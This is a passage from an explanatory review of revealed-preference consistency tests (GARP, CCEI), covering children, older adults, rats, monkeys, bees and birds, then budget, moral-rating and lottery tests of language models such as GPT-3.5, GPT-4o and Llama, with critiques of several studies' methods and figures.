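The average number of violations falls from 4.3 at age 7 to 2.1 at age 11 and then barely changes. That drop is the only difference between neighbouring age groups that is statistically significant at the 1% level. On the index, however, the undergraduates score below the sixth graders. People without violations score 1, so the averages imply that those with violations scored about 0.9 in both groups of children and about 0.83 among the undergraduates. The undergraduates who contradicted themselves therefore made larger mistakes than the children who did. They may have cared less about the snacks, although they were willing to queue for up to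 five minutes for them.

Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally. Children who passed this test might fail a harder one, and a harder test might also show more improvement between ages 11 and 21. Results also depend on the task. When Harbaugh and Krause ran Andreoni and Miller's giving experiment with children, they found considerably more violations than among college students.

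Hasty first answers seem to have caused some of the inconsistency among the youngest children. Second graders changed an average of 2.0 answers, compared with 1.2 for sixth graders and 0.75 for undergraduates. Among second graders who started with the same number of violations, those who changed more answers ended with fewer. The researchers found no such benefit in the older groups, and suggest that the older subjects who changed answers didn't have strong preferences.

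Math skill may matter too, but the evidence is weak. Among the 37 sixth graders for whom the researchers had test scores, a score two standard deviations higher went with about 0.7 fewer violations, but the margin of error runs from roughly 2.7 fewer to 1.3 more.

### Pairs of toys, and older adults

Choosing from even a short list of options may be too hard for a five-year-old, so Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) offered children aged 5 to 11 only two options at a time in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*. The children chose between toys, between ways of sharing with someone else, and between lotteries.

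A test like this works without prices, as long as the pairs overlap enough for choices to form cycles. With three toys, a child can choose from the three pairs in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, so a child choosing at random would fail one time in four. With seven toys there are 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and random choices would produce almost nine three-toy cycles on average.

Brocas and colleagues found that children's consistency was related to how well they knew their own preferences. This self-knowledge developed gradually, and differently for toys, sharing and lotteries. Improvements in logical reasoning and attention could not fully explain the pattern, nor could the decline of centration (young children's tendency to focus on only one feature of a problem). A child can therefore be consistent about toys before lotteries, so no single pass rate describes children of a given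 age.

The same group compared younger and older adults in *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults* (2019). The two age groups violated GARP about equally often and equally severely when choosing between two goods, but the older adults did worse with three. Working memory and IQ were related to consistency only in the three-good task. An earlier version, *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle*, reports that older adults relied more on simple rules of thumb, which helped them stay consistent in the two-good task.

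These results don't fully explain the Dutch data, in which older people scored about 5 percentage points lower with only two goods. Dividing points along a budget line at changing prices may be demanding even with only two goods. The gap was also small compared with the variation between people, so a smaller experiment could have missed it.

### Lever presses as money

An experimenter can give a rat a budget by limiting how many times it may press two levers that deliver different foods or drinks. The number of presses allowed is the rat's income, and the price of a drink goes up when each press delivers less of it. After about two weeks, when the rat's consumption has settled, the experimenter sets a new budget.

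Suppose a rat has 120 presses a day, and each press buys one serving of root beer or one of quinine water. It chooses 60 servings of each. The experimenter then doubles the price of root beer to two presses and raises the allowance to 180, which is exactly enough to buy the old bundle. Economists call this a compensated price rise. As with Sippel's adjusted budgets, the rat violates GARP if it now buys more than 60 servings of root beer.

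John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green summarized many experiments of this kind in a 1995 book. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons bought less of a good after a compensated price rise, but they call this a much less rigorous test than those given to people.

One reason is that each price change gives only two budgets to compare, whereas 11 menus form 55 pairs. In the example, the rat could buy anywhere from 0 to 90 root beers after the change, so it would pass two times out of three if it picked an amount at random.

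An animal would also pass if it ignored prices altogether. If it always spent half its presses on each lever, it would buy 60 of each drink before the change, and 45 root beers and 90 quinine waters after it. Any other fixed split between the levers would also lead it to buy less root beer and more quinine water, because the compensation is spread over both drinks while only root beer has become more expensive. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that many kinds of random behaviour respond to compensated price changes in this way. The pass rates of 87% and 81% are therefore weak evidence that the animals were maximizing anything.

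Kagel, Battalio and colleagues also reported more informative results in *Demand curves for animal consumers*. Essential goods were complements, meaning that when one became more expensive, animals with the same income also bought less of the other. Non-essential goods were either independent or substitutes. A rat that always made half its presses on each lever would buy the same amount of the second good whatever the price of the first, so the complements and substitutes are evidence that the animals responded to prices.

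Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) report in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* that large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour.

### Capuchins with tokens

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos taught tufted capuchin monkeys to buy food with small metal discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of a chamber, each showing a different food. The monkey handed a disc to one of them and got that person's food. It started each session with 12 discs, and one disc bought one piece of either food. Once a monkey's choices had settled, the researchers halved the price of apples and cut the budget to compensate.

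| Monkey | Discs per session | Share spent on apples | Pieces of apple per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 12, then 10 | 47%, then 69% | 5.6, then 13.8 |
| NN | 12, then 10 | 42%, then 64% | 5.0, then 12.8 |
| AG | 12, then 9 | 51%, then 50% | 6.1, then 9.0 |

All three monkeys passed, because each bought more apples after the price of apples fell. But the test was about as easy to pass as the rats' test. FL and NN could have bought up to 20 pieces of apple at the new price, and would have failed only by buying 4 or fewer. The shift in their spending towards apples is better evidence than passing the test that they noticed the price. AG may have wanted to spend equally on both foods, or may have ignored prices. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that always traded on the same side would also have spent half on each food. AG later became unresponsive, and the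 researchers dropped him from the study.

These results are averages over many sessions. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Making sense of monkey business*, point out that tests on people usually use single choices, so the same behaviour can fail a test on people but pass one on monkeys. When they treated each session as a separate choice, FL and AG violated GARP but NN did not. NN also had the fewest chances to fail, because its 6 sessions before the price change and 10 after make only 60 before-and-after pairs, compared with 154 for FL and 264 for AG.

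Allen and colleagues also tested a random utility model, in which the monkey's utility function is drawn afresh from a fixed distribution at each choice. A monkey maximizing a single utility function cannot choose a bundle inside the second budget when it faces the first and also choose a bundle inside the first when it faces the second. Under this model, therefore, the share of choices on the first line that fall inside the second budget and the share of choices on the second line that fall inside the first cannot add up to more than 100%. All three monkeys met this condition, but a monkey picking points uniformly at random from FL's two budget lines would also meet it, with shares of 67% and 20%. Passing this test is only weak evidence of stable tastes.

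### Loss aversion in the same monkeys

FL, NN and three other capuchins then took part in three experiments in which the experimenters sometimes added or removed a piece of apple before handing over the food. The results below pool each monkey's last five sessions.

| Experiment | First experimenter | Second experimenter | Trades with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows 1 piece, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
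| 2 | Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| 3 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

Whenever an experimenter gave 1 or 2 pieces, both amounts were equally likely. In the first experiment, the monkeys sensibly preferred the second experimenter, who never gave less and sometimes gave more. In the other two experiments, both experimenters gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one who showed less food. They seem to have disliked seeing food taken away.

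Chen and colleagues go further and argue that losses mattered more to the monkeys than equal gains. In the second experiment, a half chance of a gain with one experimenter and a half chance of a loss with the other both favoured the first. In the third, the only difference was a certain loss with the second experimenter. If the third experiment produced the stronger preference, then

loss > ½ loss + ½ gain

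which means that the loss counted for more than the gain. The evidence for this step is thin. The difference between 71% and 79% is statistically significant for the five monkeys together (p < 0.023), but not at the 5% level for any of them alone. Every monkey also did the third experiment last, so extra practice with the same two experimenters might explain some of the difference.

The preference for the smaller display doesn't violate GARP. Both trades in the third experiment delivered one piece of apple, so a monkey that cared only about what it ate would be indifferent between them and could pick either one every time. A GARP test on purchases can't detect this kind of bias, because the data include only what the chooser got, not how the seller presented it.

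### Rhesus monkeys and noisy choices

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, had two rhesus monkeys choose between pairs of drinks without budgets. On a touch screen, the height of a bar showed the amount of each liquid. The researchers varied one amount until the monkey chose both options equally often. Finding each such point took 80 trials, and joining points of equal appeal gives an indifference curve. One monkey, for example, would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice.

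The curves for a given pair of drinks did not cross. If two had crossed, the monkey would have been indifferent between the crossing point and a bundle on each curve, even when one of those bundles contained more of both liquids than the other.

The researchers then tested transitivity with bundles from different curves. They counted a violation when a monkey chose a bundle at least two curves below the alternative. Average violation rates ranged from 0 to 13% of trials, depending on the test. Violations of direct preferences, mostly between bundles on neighbouring curves, were generally more common, at up to 21%. One would expect this pattern from a chooser who has stable tastes but makes mistakes, and makes fewer when the options differ more in value.

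Economists count even one such choice as a violation when they test people. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues instead say that a monkey prefers one bundle to another if it chooses the first more often, and the monkeys' preferences were consistent by this definition. They also adapted the CCEI by shrinking the bundles instead of the budgets, and found scores between 0.83 and 1.

Adding a third bundle to a pair did not change which one the monkeys chose most often. But they strongly preferred that bundle to the other two, so this was an easy test of whether preferences depend on which other options are available.

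### Consistency without reasoning

Rats and pigeons presumably don't think about whether today's purchases fit with last week's, so if they pass the tests, consistency doesn't require deliberate reasoning. A chooser can avoid cycles without remembering or comparing earlier choices, as long as each option's attractiveness stays the same every time it appears. A fixed habit can also produce consistent choices, as with the rat that always spends half its presses on each lever.

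Research on children distinguishes more directly between reasoning transitively and choosing transitively. A child who can reason transitively, when told that Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, will conclude that Ted is older than Jim. Harbaugh and colleagues review developmental studies which found that this ability appears between the ages of about 7 and 9. They note that a child could be bad at such puzzles and still avoid intransitive choices.

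### Bees and birds whose choices depend on the menu

Other animals have failed tests of consistency. One requirement is that an animal that prefers bananas to apples should still do so when watermelons are available (Stevens, 2010). Researchers often test this by adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not the other. Suppose a bee can choose between a deep flower with a lot of nectar and a shallow one with less. A decoy could be another deep flower with slightly less nectar than the first. If the bee then visits the first deep flower more often, its preference depends on which other options are available.

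Parrish et al. (2018) cite studies that found such effects in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and gray jays. In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported intransitive preferences in honeybees, which he took as evidence that bees judge a flower by comparing it with the others available instead of giving each a fixed value. Allen and colleagues also list reports of irrational choices by túngara frogs picking mates and by a slime mould, which has no nervous system.

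One possible explanation for inconsistent choices is that the animal's needs changed between them. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave their monkeys 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before some sessions. The monkeys would then give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice, so choices pooled from before and after the drink could look contradictory. In the rat and monkey experiments, conditions stayed the same for weeks or months, which may be one reason those animals looked consistent.

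An animal's prospects can also make menu-dependent choices sensible. Suppose a bird feeds once a day and will starve unless it has eaten at least 2 units of food by tonight and 4 in total by tomorrow night. The same foods will be available on both days. Food A gives 2 units with probability 0.8, and food B gives 3 units with probability 0.75. Otherwise they give nothing.

If only A and B are available, eating A on both days gives the bird a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of survival. Eating B and then A gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the bird should start with A. A third food, C, always gives 1 unit, which is not enough for today but is enough for tomorrow after a successful meal of B. If C is also available, starting with B gives a 0.75 chance of survival, so the bird should switch from A to B. Someone who recorded only today's meals would see the bird's preference reverse, although it chose the best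 option for survival both times.

Natural selection could in principle favour such behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that explores when effects of the choice set might be evolutionarily optimal.

A hidden need or prospect can explain away almost any contradiction, so this reply is more convincing when it makes a prediction that a tester can check. For instance, the bird in the example should go back to A if it learns that C will be gone tomorrow. If a decoy still changes an animal's choices when its hunger and future food supply are held constant, the best remaining defence is that the animal follows a rule that usually works in the wild, though its choices in the experiment would still be inconsistent.

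## Budget tests of language models

A language model can repeat a budget test hundreds of times without getting hungry or bored. On the usual version, with 25 budgets and two goods, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all averaged above 0.99 on the CCEI, higher than most groups of people. But GPT-3.5 and two smaller models scored much lower when testers changed the format and kept the budgets the same. It is also less clear whose choices the test measures with a language model than with a monkey.

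### What counts as one subject

A GARP test assumes that all the choices come from one chooser with fixed tastes. A language model's answers depend on its version, the system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before any question), any persona in that prompt, the sampling settings, and the conversation so far. Changing any of these could change the preferences under test. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role. If a model answers first as a cautious pensioner and then as a professional gambler, there is no obvious reason to expect the two sets of choices to be consistent with each other.

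One of the sampling settings is the temperature. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and picks token i with probability

e^(z_i/T) ÷ Σ e^(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0 it always picks the first. At higher temperatures, the same model may therefore divide the same budget differently each time, and some of its contradictions may be noise.

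At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that tiny numerical differences between computer chips can still change it. Chen and colleagues ran their main test of GPT-3.5 100 times at temperature 0 for each kind of good, and counted each run of 25 choices as one observation. This is more like giving one person 100 tests than testing 100 people. Chen and colleagues found that tastes varied much less between runs than between people, as one would expect if all the runs came from one subject. The average across runs still shows how well this model does with this prompt, and one can fairly compare it with the average person's score.

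If the runs do come from one subject, a tester could also pool them to detect conflicts between runs. Suppose one run includes a purchase of (4, 8) at prices (1, 2), and another includes (8, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase cost 20 when the other bundle would have cost 16, so the pooled record violates GARP even if each run satisfies it alone.

Testers also have to decide whether the model can see its earlier choices. Chen and colleagues sent all 25 questions without a break. Wang and colleagues asked them one at a time, but kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Either way, the model can repeat the pattern of its previous answers. Starting a new conversation for each budget would show whether the same preferences reappear when the model can't see those answers. It would also meet one of the conditions of Andrews's proof about random prices.

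Some answers are unusable because the model refuses to choose, ignores the required format, or divides 100 points into amounts that don't add up to 100. Chen and colleagues left such answers out, while Wang and colleagues replaced them until they had 25 valid ones. Leaving out a choice can raise a CCEI but never lower it, and both methods hide mistakes that may be informative about the model. GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% of the time at 1. Reporting the share of invalid answers therefore makes sense, but only 4 of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported it.

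### GPT-3.5 and 347 people

Chen and colleagues published the first study of this kind in 2023. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and choose the solutions it liked most. It had 100 points to spend in each task, and each point bought between 0.1 and 1 unit of a good. They tested its understanding of the task by asking three questions 25 times each, and all its answers were correct.

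In the same study, 347 people from a representative US sample did these tasks. Each was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the test. The standard version gave prices as units per point, the second gave them as points per unit, and the third replaced the budget line with a menu of 11 options. The human averages for the standard version therefore come from only some of the 347 people.

| Goods | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | GPT-3.5, points per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
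|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in two accounts, one of which pays | 0.980 | 0.998 | 95 of 100 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 89 of 100 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and another | 0.967 | 0.997 | 81 of 100 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 92 of 100 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The scores in the table are average CCEIs. On the standard version, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people with all four pairs of goods. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. GPT-3.5 also responded to prices. The rank correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought was between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT-3.5, depending on the goods, and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people. A correlation of −1 means that the chooser always bought relatively less of a good when it became relatively more expensive.

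The other two versions offered the same budgets or points along them, but GPT-3.5 did much worse on both. With prices in points per unit, its average for sharing money fell to 0.698, close to the 0.659 that random choosers averaged on the very similar budgets of the Dutch study. The correlation with prices almost disappeared for the two accounts (−0.05) and for money today and later (−0.12), and became positive for sharing (0.27). Rounding can't explain the drop, because the researchers gave these prices to two decimals, which changes them by at most half a percent. People also became less consistent on both versions, at least when choosing between accounts or payment dates, but GPT-3.5's consistency fell more.

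### A simple rule that passes

Chen and colleagues also estimated what preferences would best explain the choices. For two goods in amounts x and y, their utility functions rank bundles in the same way as

αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ

Here α is the weight on the first good, and a higher ρ means the chooser switches more readily to the cheaper good. For the two accounts, α is the weight on the larger payoff.

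| α is the weight on | α, GPT-3.5 | ρ, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger payoff | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Money today | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Money for oneself | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Meat | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from these estimates that GPT-3.5 was somewhat more patient than people and cared more about the other person. But GPT-3.5's estimates of α and ρ are both close to 0.5 in every row, whereas a person's estimates would usually differ between choices about risk and choices about food.

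A chooser with α and ρ of exactly 0.5 divides the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys 0.8 units of one good and 0.2 of the other, she spends 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in one of the comprehension checks, where it allocated 80 points to itself and 20 to the other person at those rates. When asked about money today and in a month at the same rates, it chose 75 and 25.

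So GPT-3.5 may often have done little more than copy the ratio of the two numbers in the question. This rule always satisfies GARP because it maximizes √x + √y. Following it requires no attitude to risk, waiting or other people. The evidence that the model used this rule is indirect, and it can't have followed the rule exactly every time, though rounding to whole points could explain some of the small violations.

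The rule would also help explain why the other versions were harder. The menus listed final amounts, such as 72 dollars from one account and 2 from the other, so the prompt contained no rates to copy. The model was less consistent with the menus, even though they required no arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-3.5 relied on phrases common in its training text. It may have tended towards a "50-50 split" when prices were unfamiliar, and towards "all or nothing", meaning the first or last option, when it chose from a menu. But following one such pattern every time would not violate GARP, so the model must have switched between patterns in a way that did not follow prices, or made other mistakes.

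### Four later models

Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the GPT-3.5 study, repeated the gambling and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are much larger than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the standard version, the researchers asked one question at a time. In one variation they put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and in another they offered a menu of 21 ways to divide the points. Each average CCEI in the table comes from 100 runs.

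| Model and task | One at a time | All in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gambling | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, gambling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gambling | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gambling | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
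| Qwen2.5-7B, sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The format hardly mattered for the two large models, but every change lowered the scores of the small ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that answering everything in one prompt makes it harder for a model to reason step by step. Size may explain why the large models were less affected, but the four models also differ in their training and the temperatures used, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

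They also conclude that progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o eliminated the harm done by menus, but the two models had quite different menus. GPT-3.5 chose between pairs of dollar amounts with no rates shown, while GPT-4o chose between divisions of the points, from (0, 100) to (100, 0), with the rates still in the prompt. GPT-4o may well be better at handling menus, but its menu was also easier.

The perfect gambling scores could also reflect little more than the ability to follow an instruction and see which of two numbers is larger. The system prompt for that task told the models to maximize their payoff. A model that takes this to mean the average payoff will put all 100 points on the account with the higher rate, which satisfies GARP on any set of budgets. In another version, Wang and colleagues removed the payment rule and asked for the solutions the model liked most. GPT-4o's score fell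 by only 0.004, so its consistency did not depend on the instruction.

Qwen's choices became less consistent when Wang and colleagues multiplied all the rates by the same number, which should make no difference because relative prices stay the same. Its gambling score fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 when the rates were multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000. Its sharing score fell more gradually, from 0.994 to 0.935 at the largest stakes. A person might take more care with larger stakes, but Qwen had no money at stake, so it was probably worse at handling larger numbers.

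DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, is the newest model in these studies. A paper by Andrews, updated in August 2026, reviews the evidence but includes no budget test of a language model released that year. Results have varied so much between models and formats that the older scores are a poor guide to newer models. Andrews points out that the GPT-3.5 study used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so a new test could include many more goods and budgets.

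### Do expert personas make choices less consistent?

In the Dutch study, consistency varied with age, education and income. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer as a man, a woman, a young child, an elderly person, someone with an elementary or college education, or an Asian or African American person. None of these personas noticeably changed its CCEI. Wang and colleagues tried the same eight personas and added six occupations, including mathematician and economist, each with a list of the job's tasks. They found no significant effect in any of their 112 comparisons.

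These results do not show that the models imitate everyone equally well. If a model's score stays near 1 when it answers as a young child, it is probably not choosing as a child would, since the seven-year-olds in the snack experiment often contradicted themselves.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result. Wen instructed o1-mini, an OpenAI model designed to reason before answering, to act as a basic agent, a biotechnology expert or an economist. The basic agent averaged a CCEI of 0.916, and a second version of it averaged 0.850. The economist averaged 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127. Wen concludes that specialization conflicts with economic rationality because experts focus on the standards of their own field.

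Several numbers in Wen's study are hard to believe. Wen lists an average CCEI of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 and cites Chen and colleagues, who reported between 0.997 and 0.999. The same row lists 3 GARP violations in 100 runs. At most 3 runs could then have scored below 1, so the average could not be lower than 0.97. The biotechnology expert has 88 violations, so at least 12 of its 100 runs scored 1. For the overall average to be 0.127, the other runs would have to average less than 0.01, far below what random choosers usually score. A chooser can do worse than chance by consistently buying more of whatever is expensive, but a tester who inverted the prices by mistake would get the same result.

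Wen acknowledges that the study covers only two fields and simple tasks. Wen describes the biotechnology agents as "designed and trained" for their field, but the method only changes their instructions, so the results apply to personas rather than specialist training. Given these problems and the null result from Wang and colleagues, there is currently little reason to think expert personas make models inconsistent.

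### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using the test to train models as well as to evaluate them. The trainer gives a model a role and a series of budgets, calculates the CCEI of its choices, and adds a penalty of

1 − CCEI

to whatever else the training is trying to minimize. One batch might be about groceries, another about a retirement portfolio, and another about dividing time between tasks.

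The three-choice buyer from the section on scores bought (4, 8) at prices (1, 2), (9, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (10, 10) at prices (1, 1). Her CCEI was 0.80, so a model making the same choices would have a penalty of 0.20. If the model changed its first purchase to (5, 7.5), which also costs 20 dollars, the penalty would fall to 0.125, because that bundle would cost 17.5 of the 20 dollars available on the second occasion. But if it changed only its second purchase, from (9, 2) to (8.5, 3), the penalty would still be 0.20, even though the first two bundles would be closer together. A model's choices can therefore improve without lowering the penalty, if the improvement doesn't affect the comparison that sets the CCEI.

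A model could also reduce the penalty to zero by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its budget on each good. Other parts of the training would therefore have to teach it which consistent choices are desirable.

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) raise three objections to the proposal. The penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its weight, and the CCEI can be sensitive to how it is measured. They instead use GARP to create training data, aiming to predict what people will buy.

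The researchers started with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They created 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 budgets for three goods. For each budget, a program drew random bundles that used all the money until it found one that kept the consumer's record consistent with GARP. The researchers then trained a small set of additional parameters on 40,000 of these records and used the rest to check the training.

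They tested the trained model on 154 people who had each made 50 choices in an earlier experiment. The model saw each person's first 35 choices and predicted later ones from the new prices. Training on the artificial consumers brought its predictions 31% closer to the actual bundle for the next choice, and 17% to 18% closer on average over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. The training helped even though the artificial consumers were perfectly consistent and the people were roughly consistent. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI of all 154 was 0.870.

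This improvement is relative to Chronos-2 without the extra training, so it does not by itself show that GARP helped. The model also learned from the artificial records that people spend a fixed budget and can buy less of a good when its price rises. Training another copy on random choices from the same budgets, without removing the GARP violations, would show how much of the gain comes from consistency with GARP.

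Aguiar and Kashaev can judge their training by how well the trained model predicts real purchases, which were not used in the training. A language model trained on Andrews's penalty would need a similar outside check, because passing a budget test like those in its training would mainly show that the training had worked. A similar problem applies to the economists who chose corner bundles to avoid violating GARP.

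A pass would be more informative if the test differed from the training. For example, a trainer could train a model on groceries and retirement portfolios and test it on the time-allocation tasks. The test could also give prices in points per unit, replace the budget lines with menus, and start a new conversation for each choice. Without any such training, GPT-3.5 did badly when prices were in points per unit and when menus replaced budget lines, so a trained model that stayed consistent through all these changes would have learned more than how to answer one kind of question.

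## Tests of language models on menus, moral dilemmas and lotteries

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between lotteries, watches, films and answers to moral questions. Models can't do well on most of these tests by copying a ratio of two prices, as GPT-3.5 may have done on its budget test. But they often give a different answer when a question is repeated or its options are reordered, so researchers have to decide how much of that variation counts as inconsistency.

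### Moral answers as bundles

Seror (2024) adapted GARP to opinions in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. In October 2024, 39 models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The others were about letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent, risking harm to a few people to save many, and restricting freedom for the general good.

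A set of five ratings takes the place of a bundle. In each of 160 rounds, the model saw 100 such sets and picked one. All the sets in a round satisfied a budget equation such as

2q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5 = 12

where q_1 is the rating of the first statement, and so on. The statement with the double price changed between rounds. More agreement is not always better, so Seror also varied where each rating started. In some rounds a rating cost more the further it rose above 0, and in others the further it fell below 5. Five statements give 32 combinations of starting points, and Seror used each with five price lists.

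A model's choices under these costs reveal its preferences as long as its ideal answer costs more than 12, because the best answer within the budget then uses all of it, and every answer that costs less is worse. Seror first asked each model for its unrestricted ratings, and switched to the opposite starting points in any round where those ratings would have cost 12 or less.

Suppose all ratings start from 0, and a model picks (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) when the first statement has the double price and (1, 4, 1, 1, 1) when the second does. Each answer costs 12 in its own round but only 9 in the other round. The model therefore violates GARP, and its CCEI is 9/12 = 0.75.

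For each model, Seror made 1,000 artificial data sets by picking at random from the lists the model had seen, then compared their CCEIs with the model's. Seven models passed at the 5% level, meaning that at most 5% of the random sets scored as high as the model did.

| Model | CCEI | Random data sets scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, experimental version | 0.417 | 0.6% |
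| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 preview | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% |

GPT-4o also scored 0.333, but it failed because 30% of its random data sets did at least as well. With this many models, about two would pass by luck if all of them chose at random. Seven passed, which is more than luck would usually produce, but one or two of them may have been lucky. Most of the models did no better than chance. A few, including a Mistral model, described their answers as random selections. Several others picked the first option every time, which amounts to random choice because the lists were in random order.

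The main weakness is that the lists often omitted the option a consistent model would prefer. Each budget equation has 521 whole-number solutions, but the model was shown only 100 of them, so its preferred option was missing about four times in five. Seror therefore treats the scores as a lower bound on consistency. Running a simulated chooser with fixed preferences through the same lists would show how high a score was possible.

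Seror also estimated the seven models' ideal ratings, which were close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.06. These estimates may be weak evidence about the models' morals. Ratings start from 0 as often as from 5, so the estimates for a random chooser would also tend towards 2.5, and the models were only modestly more consistent than random choosers.

The claim that the seven models share a core of moral reasoning is weak for a similar reason. Seror mixed their answers into 500 artificial samples and sorted the models into groups whose combined choices were consistent. Any two models landed in the same group in 24% to 48% of the samples. But Seror shrank the budgets to a third for this test, so a comparison counted only if the rejected answer cost 4 or less out of 12. With fewer comparisons counted, models with quite different views could look compatible.

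### When each choice is a probability

Seror's test treats each answer as final, but at a temperature above 0, each answer is a random draw. If a model picks gamble a over gamble b in 14 of 20 tries, its probability of choosing a seems to be about 0.7. The other six answers don't contradict the 14, since all 20 came from the same distribution. The tester therefore needs to define consistency in terms of the probabilities.

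One definition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if the model chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it also chooses a over c at least half the time.

The other is the random utility model, as in the capuchin study. Every draw of the utility function ranks the options from best to worst, so no single draw contains a cycle. For any three options, this implies the triangle condition:

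P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

No ranking can put a over b, b over c and c over a. Each draw therefore satisfies at most two of the three, so the average number satisfied over all draws can't exceed 2.

Suppose a model chooses a over b with probability 0.8, b over c with probability 0.8, and c over a with probability 0.6. If each choice followed a ranking drawn at random, all three preferences would have to hold together in at least 20% of the draws, because the probabilities sum to 2.2. But the three preferences form a cycle, which no ranking can contain, so no mixture of rankings can produce these choices.

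The two definitions can disagree, as these examples show:

| P(a over b) | P(b over c) | P(c over a) | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Fails | Holds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Holds | Holds |

The choices in the second row could come from a model that switches between several rankings. In the third row, the more frequent choices form a ranking. But a model that chooses a over b and b over c that often should choose a over c at least 80% of the time, and this one does so only 60% of the time.

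A model that chooses at random between the options in every pair produces the last row and passes both tests, just as a monkey choosing at random could have passed the capuchin test. A pass is therefore weak evidence of rational choice unless the model also chooses decisively.

The tester sees only frequencies, which differ from the true probabilities by luck. If the probabilities in the first row are estimates from n answers per pair, the standard error of their sum is

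√((0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24)/n)

which is 0.17 for 20 answers and 0.017 for 2,000. The sum exceeds the limit by 0.2. With 20 answers per pair this could easily be luck, but with 2,000 it almost certainly isn't.

### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed a set of gambles in 1969 to elicit cyclic preferences. The gambles range in small steps from a 7/24 chance of 5 dollars to an 11/24 chance of 4 dollars. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in probability and choose the larger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

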